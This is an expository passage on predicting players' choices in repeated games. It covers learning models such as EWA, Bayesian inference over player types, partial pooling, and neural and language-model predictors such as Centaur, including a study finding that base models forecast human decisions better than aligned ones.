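In the theory of learning, the distinction between proportions and order corresponds to two kinds of convergence. Play converges in time average if the overall frequencies of the actions approach the equilibrium frequencies. It converges in behaviour if the players come to randomise with the equilibrium probabilities in each round. A player who alternates predictably between two actions can meet the first requirement but not the second.

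Cason and colleagues credit Brown and Rosenthal with raising this distinction in the experimental literature, and they describe the same pattern in markets. In several experiments with a few competing sellers, average price frequencies approximated the equilibrium, but prices kept cycling. A buyer could have timed a purchase by watching the cycle, but not from the frequencies alone.

Fictitious play, the method of forecasting opponents from a tally of their past moves, can converge to a mixed equilibrium only in time average, because each player always chooses the action that looks best against the tally and never deliberately randomises. Stochastic fictitious play adds some randomness to the response, and behaviour itself can then converge as well. However, if players also give recent moves more weight, their play may come near equilibrium but always remain somewhat correlated between rounds.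 Cason and colleagues acknowledge that an experimenter who finds such a correlation therefore has three possible explanations: play may be moving away from equilibrium, may have come as close as it ever will, or may need more rounds.

### Reinforcement, beliefs and a model that combines them

If players respond to what has happened so far, a forecaster needs a model of how they respond. In the study of games, reinforcement learning is a model in which players repeat actions that have brought them good results. In belief learning, of which fictitious play is the classic example, players use past moves to forecast what their opponents will do and respond to that forecast.

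Reinforcement learning and belief learning can predict opposite reactions to the same event. Suppose a player stays out of a market, collects the fixed payment for doing so, and then learns that hardly anyone entered. A reinforcement learner becomes more inclined to stay out again because the payment was decent, while a belief learner becomes more inclined to enter because it now expects few entrants.

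Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho combined both ideas in 1999 in a model called experience-weighted attraction, or EWA. Each action j has an attraction Aⱼ(t), which measures how appealing the action is to the player at time t. Cason and colleagues give the rules for updating it as

N(t) = ρN(t − 1) + 1

Aⱼ(t) = {φN(t − 1)Aⱼ(t − 1) + [δ + (1 − δ)Iⱼ(t − 1)]πⱼ(t − 1)} / N(t).

Here πⱼ is what action j earned in the last round, or would have earned if the player had chosen it. Iⱼ is 1 if the player did choose it and 0 otherwise. N keeps count of the player's experience. The player then chooses action j with probability

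Pⱼ(t) = exp(λAⱼ(t)) / Σₖ exp(λAₖ(t)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions. The parameters have the following roles:

| Parameter | What it controls |
|---|---|
| δ | The weight on payoffs the player missed by choosing something else. At 0 only actual payoffs count, and at 1 missed payoffs count just as much. |
| φ | How much of the old attractions survives each round. Lower values mean faster forgetting. |
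| ρ | How quickly the experience count fades. When ρ equals φ, attractions are averages of past payoffs. When ρ is 0, they are running totals. |
| λ | How strongly attractions affect choice. At 0 the player chooses at random, and at very high values almost always takes the most attractive action. |

Setting δ to 1 and ρ equal to φ gives belief learning. Each attraction is then an average of what the action would have earned against the opponent's past moves, which equals its expected payoff if the opponent's next move follows those past frequencies. When φ and ρ are both 1, all past moves count equally, as in classic fictitious play. When they are below 1, recent moves count more. Setting δ to 0 gives forms of reinforcement learning.

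A round of matching pennies illustrates the updating. Suppose heads and tails both start with an attraction of 0, ρ is 0 and λ is 1. The matcher plays heads, the opponent plays tails, and the matcher loses a penny. The attraction of heads falls to −1. Tails would have won a penny, so its attraction rises to δ. The probability that the matcher plays tails next is therefore 0.73 for a pure reinforcement learner (δ = 0) and 0.88 for a player with δ = 1.

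δ cannot be estimated from this difference alone, because a reinforcement learner with λ at 2 would also play tails with probability 0.88. In matching pennies, the side not chosen would always have earned the negative of the chosen side's payoff. If both sides start out equally attractive, the probabilities therefore depend on δ and λ only through the product λ(1 + δ). No record of this game, however long, can show whether the player learns by reinforcement or from beliefs. Both models give the same predictions here, so choosing the wrong one does not make the forecast worse until the player moves on to a different game.

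The way players learn can affect how often they choose each action, as well as the order of their choices. Cason and colleagues tested this with two versions of rock-paper-scissors that had a fourth action, called Dumb. In equilibrium, players choose Dumb half the time in both versions. If they learn by weighted fictitious play, their choices should settle near equilibrium in one version, but in the other they should cycle among rock, paper and scissors and abandon Dumb. In the second version, when the stakes were high, people did choose Dumb less often than in the other conditions, and their play was further from equilibrium. Learning theory had correctly predicted where equilibrium would do worst, but people were still far from abandoning Dumb as it predicted.

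### Estimates for one player at a time

Researchers often fit a learning model by pooled estimation, with one set of parameters for everybody. This ignores differences like those among O'Neill's players, and Nathaniel Wilcox has found that it can also bias the parameter estimates. Ho, Wang and Camerer, in *Individual Differences in EWA Learning with Partial Payoff Information*, estimated the parameters separately for each player.

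The original model requires the payoffs that unchosen actions would have earned, but players often don't know these. Someone who folds in poker, for example, may never learn whether the hand would have won. Ho and colleagues also studied games in which players knew only the set of possible payoffs they had missed, and tried three assumptions about how players estimate a missed payoff. A player might use the last payoff actually received from that action, guess the missed payoff correctly, or take the average of the payoffs that were possible given what happened. All three improved the model's predictions.

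The individual estimates fell into two clusters, and neither matched traditional reinforcement or belief learning. This counts against the common practice of asking which of the two theories describes people. It also suggests that players differ in how they learn as well as in how often they choose each action. The clusters don't show that each player's estimates were precise, because many noisy estimates together can reveal a pattern that no single one could.

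### How long a record has to be

Precision is the main difficulty with this approach. If a player has cooperated in five of ten rounds, the estimated rate is 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/10) = 0.158, or about 16 percentage points. The usual 95% interval runs from 19% to 81%. It includes both people who defect four times in five and people who cooperate four times in five. Halving the error takes four times as many moves:

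| Moves on record | Standard error at an observed rate of 50% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points |
| 40 | 7.9 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points |

This applies when there is a single number to estimate and the moves are independent. EWA has four parameters for each player, plus the starting attractions. Estes and Maddox could not recover every parameter of a complex model, even from individual data.

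Short records are especially risky under log loss. If a player has cooperated in all three recorded rounds, a forecaster who relies only on the observed frequency will give defection a probability of zero, and the loss will be infinite if the player then defects. Adding one imaginary cooperation and one imaginary defection to the count prevents this, as does partial pooling, which draws each player's estimates towards the group average. But both remedies use information from outside the player's record, which somewhat weakens the case for relying on the record alone.

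Longer records are often available. O'Neill's players made 105 moves each, enough to bring the standard error below 5 percentage points. Chess sites hold thousands of games by the same people, and anyone can question a language model as often as they can pay for; Foster collected 1,440 replies from one model. But a longer record helps only if the agent keeps the same policy. In the example of the 100 learners, someone who discovers the rule at trial 90 has guessed on the first 89. A forecaster who gives all those trials equal weight will predict that this learner will be right about 50% of the time, when the learner will be right every time from then on.

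## The case for learning types from the group and matching each agent to one

A forecaster that meets a new player has no record of that player, but may have records of many others. If most players follow one of a few policies, called types, the forecaster can learn the types from earlier players. It then needs only enough moves from the new player to work out which type that player follows.

The forecaster first uses the group's records to estimate what the types are and what share of people belongs to each. These shares are the starting probabilities that a new player belongs to each type. After each move, the forecaster updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the chance that a player of that type would have made the move, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. The forecast for the next move is the average of the types' chances of cooperating, weighted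 by their current probabilities.

### Two moves by an unknown opponent

Suppose that 20% of players always cooperate, 30% always defect and 50% play tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation. Everyone makes the opposite move by mistake 5% of the time. The first forecast of cooperation is

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.68.

In the first round, the forecaster defects and the opponent cooperates. This makes it very unlikely that the opponent always defects, and raises the probability of tit-for-tat to 70%. But a tit-for-tat player will now copy the forecaster's defection, so the forecast of cooperation falls to 30%, although the only move on record is a cooperative one. The opponent does defect, which leaves little doubt about the type:

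| | At the start | After the opponent cooperates | After the opponent then defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20% | 27.9% | 2% |
| Always defect | 30% | 2.2% | 3% |
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 69.9% | 95% |
| Forecast of cooperation | 68% | 30% | 92% or 7% |

The last forecast is 92% if the forecaster cooperated in the second round and 7% if it defected. Someone who only tallied the opponent's moves would count one cooperation and one defection, and would forecast 50% in both cases.

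The starting shares don't have to be very accurate. If the forecaster had begun by giving each type a probability of one third, the same two moves would have raised tit-for-tat to 90%.

The forecaster's own moves matter more. If it had cooperated in the first round, it would have expected both a tit-for-tat player and one who always cooperates to cooperate next, so the opponent's reply could not have told them apart. The odds would have stayed at 5 to 2 in favour of tit-for-tat for as long as the forecaster kept cooperating. Its forecasts would have been good during that time, but if it then defected, it would forecast a 31% chance of cooperation in the next round, when the true chance is 5% for a tit-for-tat player and 95% for one who always cooperates.

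Log loss gives a guarantee for this method. The probability that the mixture assigns to a whole sequence of moves is the sum, over all types, of the type's starting share times the probability of the sequence under that type. It can't be smaller than any one term of the sum. If the true type has share s, it follows that

total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of a forecaster who knew the type + ln(1/s).

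For tit-for-tat, with a share of one half, not knowing the type adds at most 0.693 to the total log loss, however long the sequence. In the example, the mixture's log loss over the two moves is 0.744, compared with 0.103 for a predictor that knew the opponent's type. The difference, 0.641, is nearly all of the possible extra loss. This bound holds only if the true type is in the set.

### Types in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

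The most common way to estimate types from repeated prisoner's dilemmas is a method that the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011, according to Cooper and Kagel (2023), in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. The researcher makes a list of candidate strategies and compares each player's moves with the moves that each strategy would have made in the same position. If they agree h times and disagree m times, and players err with probability e, the probability of the record under that strategy is

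(1 − e)^h × e^m.

The researcher then finds the shares and error rate that make the players' combined records most probable. One way is to guess the shares, use Bayes' rule to calculate each player's type probabilities, and average those probabilities across players to get new shares. The researcher repeats the last two steps with the new shares until they stop changing.

The method infers strategies from moves, so its results need checking against known strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had participants specify their strategies. Three accounted for most choices: always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for the rest of the game. Statistical estimates from the round-by-round choices recovered the strategies fairly well, but only under certain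 conditions.

This supports using a short list of types. The share of people in each type is harder to carry over to new situations, because Dal Bó and Fréchette also found that people's strategies varied systematically with the parameters of the game. A forecaster should therefore take the starting shares from games with similar payoffs and a similar chance of continuing.

Cooper and Kagel checked the estimates another way, by reading what teammates wrote to each other. They had 58 teams of two students play a prisoner's dilemma in which each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another. Each team got 105 points if both teams cooperated and 75 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 175 and the other got 5. Teammates discussed each move by text message and had to agree on it.

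The teams' messages pointed more often to grim trigger and its more forgiving variants, while the statistical method gave more weight to tit-for-tat and its variants. The two differed because teams rarely had a complete strategy. They typically planned to cooperate for a few rounds and switch to defection if the other team kept defecting. When something unexpected happened, they improvised, and moves that looked like tit-for-tat were often improvised attempts to get back to mutual cooperation.

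This result is a bigger problem for a psychologist than for a forecaster. If improvising teams behave like tit-for-tat players in common situations, mislabelling them as tit-for-tat players will still give the right forecasts there. The forecasts may fail in unusual situations, where a real tit-for-tat player would still have a rule to follow but an improvising team would have to think of something new.

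### Types in public goods games

Researchers have also looked for types in public goods games, where each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a common fund. Suppose four players have 20 points each, and every point contributed gives 0.4 points to each of the four. The group receives 1.6 points for each point contributed, but the contributor gets back only 0.4 and loses 0.6. A player who cares only about their own points will contribute nothing.

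A single contribution of zero doesn't show whether a player is selfish or expects everyone else to contribute nothing. To separate the two, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked participants how much they would contribute for different levels of contribution by the others. The answers give a player's policy without a long history of play. About a third of participants were free riders, who contributed nothing whatever the others did. Another 50% were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when others did.

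These types have replicated well. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional Cooperation*, combined data from 17 replications, with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, while very few people contributed regardless of what others did. The studies had not always used the same criteria to sort people into types, so Thöni and Volk had to refine the definitions before comparing the results.

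The usual description of a type may not hold in every game. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) identified a quarter of their participants as "strong" conditional cooperators and tracked how their contributions changed with the financial incentives. These participants matched other people's contributions only when doing so made the group better off. A forecaster who had described this type as "matches what others give" would have predicted their behaviour correctly in the standard game but not in games where contributions were wasteful. To apply a type to a new game, a forecaster needs a description of the policy that covers that game too.

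### Players who mix strategies

The approach so far assumes that each player belongs to a single type. Cobo-López, Godoy-Lorite and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal prediction of decisions and model selection in social dilemmas*, tested this assumption on 541 players from the Barcelona festival experiment. The players had played an average of 14 one-off games each, with different payoffs and against random, unknown opponents. Cobo-López and colleagues left out the first four rounds because behaviour was erratic. They then hid a fifth of the remaining decisions, fitted their models to the rest, and repeated this until each fifth had served as the test.

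They compared three models:

| Model | Share of hidden decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Standard categories of games, with players grouped by how often they cooperate in each category | 68.3% |
| Each player belongs to one group, with the groups of games learned from the data | 71.4% |
| Each player mixes three strategies | 74.4% |

The last two are block models, which sort players and games into groups at the same time. In the one-group version, the chance that a player cooperates depends only on the player's group k and the game's group ℓ, and is written p(k, ℓ). The model needed about 20 groups of players, although five or six of them typically covered more than half the people. In the mixing version, player i uses strategy k with probability θ(i, k), and game g belongs to group ℓ with probability η(g, ℓ). The chance of cooperation is then

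P(i cooperates in g) = Σ θ(i, k) η(g, ℓ) p(k, ℓ),

where the sum runs over all combinations of strategies and groups of games. In practice nearly every game ended up in one group, so the improvement came from letting players mix.

The most common of the three strategies, which Cobo-López and colleagues call envious, was to cooperate only if a lone cooperator would earn at least as much as the defector. Another was closer to self-interest and meant cooperating in about half the games, but never in the prisoner's dilemma. The last covered behaviour that was hard to explain, including cooperation in most prisoner's dilemmas. The model included it partly because a single defection in some games would otherwise have had zero probability, but it accounted for about a quarter of all decisions.

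The gain from mixing is real, because the models were scored on decisions that weren't used to fit them. It is less clear whether people actually switch between strategies. In a game where the envious strategy defects, a player who used it 60% of the time, and otherwise used a strategy that cooperates in that game, would cooperate 40% of the time. A player who always had a 40% chance of cooperating in such games would look the same. The forecaster doesn't have to decide between these explanations, but does have to stop treating types as mutually exclusive. Otherwise Bayes' rule will eventually put nearly all the probability on the single type that best fits a mixing player, and the forecasts will be too extreme.

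### Drawing individual estimates towards the group

If people differ by degrees, a forecaster can do without types and use partial pooling, which draws each player's estimate towards the group average. For a player who has cooperated x times in n moves, in a population with an average cooperation rate of m, the estimate is

(x + km) / (n + k).

In effect, the forecaster adds k imaginary moves by an average member of the group to the player's own record. The value of k that minimizes expected squared error is (mean of p(1 − p)) / v. As shown earlier, this is also the record length at which a player's own frequency becomes as accurate as the group average. At that length, the combined estimate has half the expected squared error of either alone.

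If a player has cooperated in nine of ten moves, and cooperation rates in the population average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, k is 24 and the estimate is (9 + 12)/(10 + 24) = 62%. If the standard deviation is 30 points, k is only 1.8 and the estimate is 84%. The same record can therefore lead to very different forecasts, and we need data on other people to choose between them.

When an agent has a long record, that record counts for more than the group average. In O'Neill's card game, one player chose the joker in 72% of 105 rounds, while players in that role averaged 43%. With the spread of rates estimated earlier, k is about 29 and partial pooling puts this player's rate at 66%. That is still far from the equilibrium rate of 40%, so the opponent would have lost little by using this more cautious estimate.

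Partial pooling works less well if the population falls into a few sharply different groups. In the earlier population, where half the members cooperate 90% of the time and half 10%, partial pooling and type inference both give an 82% chance of cooperation after a single cooperative move. After ten in a row, partial pooling predicts 97%, a rate that nobody in the population has, while type inference correctly predicts 90%.

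The same idea extends to models with several parameters. James Bland's *Application: Experience-Weighted Attraction* reanalysed the rock-paper-scissors experiment of Cason and colleagues, in which most participants had played 80 rounds. When Bland fitted one set of parameters to everybody, the estimated weight that players gave to missed payoffs was 0.01. With separate parameters for each player, drawn towards the group average, the mean weight was 0.07. Both estimates are close to pure reinforcement learning, but they differ in the direction that Wilcox's work on pooled estimation predicts. Many individual estimates of another parameter, the rate at which experience fades, remained very uncertain even though they drew on data from the whole group.

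Fine-tuning is the neural-network counterpart of partial pooling. The researcher trains a network on many people's moves, then continues training it on one person's. The weights from the first round of training act as the group average, and a few more training steps will not move the network far from them. Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues did this for chess in 2022. They adapted copies of Maia, a network trained to predict the moves of human players in general, to individual players. The adapted copies predicted those players' moves more accurately than the original did, and could also help identify an unnamed player from a set of moves.

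### When the right type is missing

Types let a forecaster learn quickly because they rule out most possible policies in advance. If a player's actual policy is among those ruled out, the forecaster may become confident in the wrong one.

The worked example left out grim trigger, one of the three most popular strategies in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment. A grim player who makes no mistakes would have made the same first two moves, cooperating and then defecting in response to the forecaster's defection. Suppose the forecaster cooperates from the second round on. In the third round, it gives tit-for-tat a probability of 95% and forecasts cooperation with probability 92%, but the grim player defects, for a loss of 2.56. After another defection in the fourth round, the forecaster gives "always defect" a probability of 92%.

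For the rest of this game, that wrong conclusion does little harm because the grim player will always defect. But when the two meet again in a new game, the forecaster assigns a probability of only 12% to cooperation in the first round, although grim players always open with cooperation unless they make a mistake. The probabilities from Bayes' rule always add up to 1, even when every type on the list is wrong, so they don't reveal the error. To detect it, the forecaster has to check whether its losses are higher than expected under any of its types.

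One reply is to use a much longer list. The guarantee given earlier shows that this adds little log loss. With 32 equally likely hypotheses, not knowing the right one adds at most ln 32 = 3.47 to the total loss, or 0.0035 per round over 1,000 rounds.

An agent for repeated rock-paper-scissors takes this approach, although it chooses by vote instead of using Bayes' rule. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs to play the game, each designed to beat a mixture of the earlier ones. The most successful program has 32 predictors, each of which forecasts the opponent's next move every round. Some find earlier points in the game where the last one to eight moves were the same, and look up what the opponent did next. Others predict that the opponent will repeat what it did between two and twelve rounds ago, or copy the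 program's last move. Six predict how the opponent would respond if it were also trying to predict the program.

Each predictor's score goes up by one whenever its forecast is right. The weight of its vote is its score raised to the fifth power, so doubling the score multiplies the weight by 32. The program then plays the move that beats the forecast with the most total weight.

Hennes and colleagues tested the program against 43 others, most of which people had written for competitions around the year 2000. It averaged 238 more wins than losses per 1,000 rounds, which would have put it between second and third place in the competition. This was the best of five runs with the same set-up, and the five averaged 168. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's training data probably included writing about rock-paper-scissors strategies. Using many predictors wasn't new, since the competition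 winners had also relied on large sets of predictors and counter-strategies.

Unlike the types in the worked example, most of the predictors start with no knowledge of how anyone plays. They learn only from the current opponent, so the more detailed ones need long records. Rock-paper-scissors has 6,561 possible sequences of eight moves, and most of them never occur in a match of 1,000 rounds. A predictor that has not seen the current sequence before doesn't vote. The program therefore covers many hypotheses but loses the advantage of learning from other players first.

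### When a player changes type

Even a complete list of types will fail if players switch types. In Cooper and Kagel's experiment, always defecting was the most common strategy at the start. More than half of the teams that began with it later switched to a more cooperative strategy, and few went back. Teams were slow to change in any one round, since the side that wanted to keep the current policy won 87% of disagreements. But a session lasted about ten games, and a forecaster who classified a team from its first game would often have been wrong by the last.

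A forecaster who uses Bayes' rule in its usual form is slow to detect such a change because the rule gives old and new moves equal weight. Suppose the forecaster considers two types, "always cooperate" and "always defect", and starts by treating them as equally likely. If a player cooperates for 500 rounds and then begins to defect, the two types become equally likely again only after 500 defections.

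The usual remedy is to give old evidence less weight. The program Gemini wrote multiplies every predictor's score by 0.985 before each update, so a correct forecast counts half as much after about 46 rounds. Suppose one predictor has been right for 500 rounds and another has always been wrong, and then the second is always right and the first always wrong. The second has the higher score after 46 rounds. With a factor of 0.9, this would take seven rounds.

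Forgetting discards useful evidence when players don't change. With a factor of 0.985, the evidence never amounts to more than about 67 rounds, however long the match. That is enough to tell a cooperator from a defector, but not to tell a player who cooperates 55% of the time from one who cooperates 50% of the time. On average, 67 rounds of evidence shift the odds between those two by a factor of about 1.4. A forecaster who remembered all 1,000 rounds of a match would typically reach odds of about 150 to 1.

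## The case for one predictor trained on everybody's histories

Type inference needs a list of types, which someone has to write or estimate, but a neural network can do without one. The forecaster trains a single network on the records of many players to predict each move from the moves before it, and then gives it a new player's record as input. If the training succeeds, the network will make the same forecasts as someone who knew the types and applied Bayes' rule.

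### Learning types without a list

Of the 1,000 opponents in the earlier example, 200 always cooperate, 300 always defect and 500 play tit-for-tat, all with a 5% error rate. In the first round, the forecaster defects and 680 of the opponents cooperate. About 205 of those 680, or 30%, cooperate again in the second round. A network trained on many such records therefore minimises its log loss after this first round by forecasting a 30% chance of cooperation, the same figure that Bayes' rule gave using the probabilities of the three types.

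The same is true of any history h. The best forecast of action a is the share of players with that history who go on to choose a, and this share equals

P(a | h) = Σ P(k | h) P(a | h, k),

where the sum runs over the types k. The network only has to get the left-hand side right. It can't do this by memorising, because two players with two actions each can produce about a trillion different histories in 20 rounds. It has to generalise from the histories in its training data, and one efficient way to do so is to work out what kind of player would produce the record.

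Training can also teach a network how quickly to discount old evidence, so nobody has to choose a forgetting factor by hand. If players in the training records often change policy, their recent moves will predict better than their old ones, and the network can learn to give recent moves more weight.

All this depends on the training population. The network bases its initial estimate of how common each policy is on the training records, so it will be slow to recognise a policy that was rare there but is common among the players it now has to predict. The records must also include situations in which the types behave differently, such as defections by a partner, which distinguish tit-for-tat players from unconditional cooperators.

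Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind built a network of this kind, called ToMnet, in 2018. It observed simulated agents moving around small grid worlds. One part of the network summarised an agent's past behaviour in a few numbers, and another part used them to predict what the agent would do next. In one experiment, each agent chose its moves at random, with its own fixed probabilities. ToMnet's predictions were close to those given by Bayes' rule when the agents came from the population it had trained on, and worse when they came from a population that was either more random or less random.

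### Twelve games, each predicted from the other eleven

Kolumbus and Noti gave an early demonstration with people, using the records of Selten and Chmura's 108 sessions. They dropped the first and last ten rounds of each session, which left 155,520 decisions to predict. For each of the 12 games, they trained a network on the other 11 and tested it on that game.

The network received only the moves of the player and the player's opponents in the last 20 rounds, not the payoffs. The best results came from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every point in the record, so a filter that spans five rounds can detect a pattern such as a switch after two identical moves by the opponent, wherever it occurs.

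The convolutional network predicted 79.5% of moves correctly, with a log loss of 0.42. Kolumbus and Noti also calculated what someone would have earned by playing the best response to each forecast. The network's forecasts would have earned 87.5% of what perfect foresight would have, compared with 78.3% for the best fixed forecast, which used the actual frequencies in the game being predicted. The network closed about two fifths of the gap between the best fixed forecast and perfect foresight. The calculation takes the recorded moves as given, so it leaves out how opponents might have reacted to someone who kept anticipating them.

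The network also beat a reinforcement learning model and a version of fictitious play, both with parameters fitted to the other 11 games. Predicting that players would repeat their last move was a harder baseline to beat. The convolutional network beat it by about five percentage points, but a recurrent network, a design that many researchers use for sequences, was right 74.5% of the time and did only about as well as the baseline. Training on everybody's histories therefore did not give every kind of network an advantage over predicting repetition.

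Pooling the games helped. A convolutional network trained only on other sessions of the same game had a higher log loss and lower accuracy than one trained on the 11 other games. Even in the six games with the most sessions, the same-game network's accuracy was only 77.6%. Having more data apparently mattered more than having data from the same game.

Forecasts improved as the history grew to about 20 rounds, but longer histories, up to 100 rounds, brought no further gain. With only one past round, the network did little better than the repetition rule. Kolumbus and Noti also trained networks that were given the payoffs. These did better when the history was short, but with more than 11 past rounds the networks given only moves were more accurate, so a longer record of moves apparently made the payoffs redundant.

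An estimate of how often a player chooses an action, based only on twenty rounds of that player's moves, would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The network needed so few rounds because it had already learned from other players which patterns to look for. But this doesn't establish that it was identifying types. It may have learned that some players switch more often than others, or that nearly everybody switches after certain sequences of moves. Either would make a longer history useful, and Kolumbus and Noti emphasise the regularities that players share.

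### How much comes from repeating the last move

A much simpler model scored higher on a different game. *Predicting Human Cooperation* (Nay and Vorobeychik, 2016) combined 168,386 decisions from 30 designs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It predicted the decisions in each design from those in the other 29, using a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The inputs were features of the game, the round number and both players' moves in the previous round.

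After the first round, the regression predicted 86% of moves correctly, compared with 62% for a forecast based on the average level of cooperation. A version of the EWA learning model that adjusts its own parameters also scored 62%. In the first round, when there was no history to use, the regression predicted 68% of moves correctly.

The player's own last move was the strongest predictor, but Nay and Vorobeychik did not test the simple rule that players repeat their last move. That rule would probably have achieved most of the 86%. If both players have just cooperated or both have just defected, the regression will normally predict more of the same, so its predictions will rarely differ from the rule's. If it predicted a switch in a tenth of cases and were right in two thirds of them, repetition would score about 83%.

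The 86% also can't be compared directly with Kolumbus and Noti's 79.5%. Partners in a prisoner's dilemma often settle into steady cooperation or defection, whereas the 12 games reward players for being hard to predict. A model's gain in accuracy over predicting repetition better measures what it has learned from the history.

A regression on only one past round can capture very little about the player. It makes the same forecast for someone who has cooperated ten times in a row as for someone who has just cooperated after nine defections, if their partners made the same last move. Its accuracy therefore shows that cooperation is persistent, but not that a pooled predictor can recognise types of player.

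### Language models before and after alignment training

Language models begin as predictors trained on everybody's records, in this case texts written by a vast number of people. Developers first train a model by log loss to predict the next piece of text. To do this well, the model has to pick up what kind of person is writing. Most models then go through alignment training, which uses human judgements to make their answers more helpful and acceptable. This stage no longer rewards the model for matching how often people do each thing.

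*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it that had gone through alignment training. The models predicted 10,050 decisions by people who were bargaining over money, negotiating a price, deciding whether to trust a seller, or playing the prisoner's dilemma or one other repeated game. Each model read the rules and the history so far, and its forecast was the probability it gave to each possible decision. In each of these four groups of games, the model in each pair whose forecasts correlated better with people's decisions won the comparison.

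The base models won 213 comparisons and the aligned models 22. This leaves out pairs in which both models predicted poorly or either often failed to give a recognisable decision. Without these exclusions, the score was 380 to 100. The result reversed when there was no history:

| Decisions | Wins for base models | Wins for aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
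| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment training shifts forecasts towards behaviour that people approve of. This would help when people act much as textbooks recommend, but not when they bluff, retaliate or respond to what happened earlier. Base models still beat aligned models by five to one when both received the same plain text, so prompt format doesn't explain the difference.

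Among the first-round reversals, only the one in bargaining was statistically significant. The one-shot result is hard to assess because the stated filter removes pairs in which both models' correlations fall below 0.3, yet none of the correlations listed for individual models in those games exceeds 0.16. The comparisons are also not fully independent, since 32 of the 120 pairs came from the Qwen family alone. No model had more than 72 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the largest current models, though the advantage of base models grew with size within the range tested.

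The later-round result is what one would expect if base models infer who they are dealing with, but it has other possible explanations. The correlations pool all the decisions in a group of games, so a model can score well by predicting from the situation alone. Suppose people accept 90% of generous offers and 10% of stingy ones, and half the offers are generous. Predictions based only on the offer would then have a correlation of 0.8 with the decisions. The models' correlations were much lower, at most 0.51 in any of the four groups.

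Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the advantage comes from modelling the other player, from making better use of the history, or from the novelty of the sequences. Their participants played against language models, mostly without knowing it, so the histories may differ from those two people would produce.

### Centaur

One can also train a language model directly on human decisions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected data from 160 psychological experiments with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text and fine-tuned the open model Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts, counting only the participants' choices towards the training loss. The resulting model, Centaur, can use everything a participant has done so far in the session to predict their next choice.

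Binz, Akata and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for established cognitive models. It also predicted better than a cognitive model, with a log loss of 0.51 compared with 0.61, when a familiar task had an unfamiliar cover story involving magic carpets instead of spaceships.

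However, the cognitive models had to use one set of parameters for everybody. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit such models to each participant and test them on that person's remaining choices. Unlike its competitors, Centaur could adapt to a participant's record, so part of its lead may come from adapting to individuals rather than from anything special about neural networks.

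One application of Centaur supports this. In an experiment where people chose between two products using expert ratings, Binz and colleagues used Centaur to find choices that existing models had failed to predict, and built a simple formula that combined two rules of thumb. When they fitted the formula separately to each participant, it matched Centaur on a measure that penalises extra parameters.

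Centaur can partly reproduce the differences between people. In a task that separates people who repeat actions that were just rewarded from people who plan ahead, its simulated participants included both kinds and mixtures of the two, as the human participants did. But a simulator can match this variety without being able to identify which kind a particular person is.

Centaur's accuracy also depends heavily on the population it was trained on. In one experiment, participants had to predict the moves of either people or an artificial agent in four economic games. In the participants' place, Centaur predicted people's moves correctly 64% of the time and the artificial agent's 35% of the time. Binz and colleagues count this in its favour because the human participants had shown the same pattern. Forecasting the behaviour of software agents would require training on data from such agents.

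Most of the scores above come from predicting one choice at a time, given the participant's real history up to that point. In a free-running simulation, the model instead continues from its own earlier choices. Namazova and colleagues compared the two methods on a task with two options, one that paid off 80% of the time and one that paid off 20% of the time. After 50 trials, the probabilities swapped without warning. A rule that usually repeats the last choice predicts a real learner quite well, because the learner changes options only occasionally and each change is included in the rule's input on the next trial. When the rule runs on its own, it never responds to the swap because it doesn't use rewards.

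Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when it generated its own choices, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that was no longer rewarded. Llama adapted more like the learner. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur did worse than a specialised model at both prediction and simulation. These failures matter more for simulating a whole game than for predicting only the next move.

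Critics have also questioned what Centaur learned. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that other language models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur in the task that separates planners from repeaters, when they were given information about the task but not trained on it. Training on everybody's histories may therefore add less than the comparison with Llama suggests, at least in that task. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes researchers' argument that Centaur relies on statistical shortcuts in its training data instead of the meaning of the questions. If so, its forecasts could fail when the wording changes, although the magic-carpet result suggests that they remain accurate after some changes.

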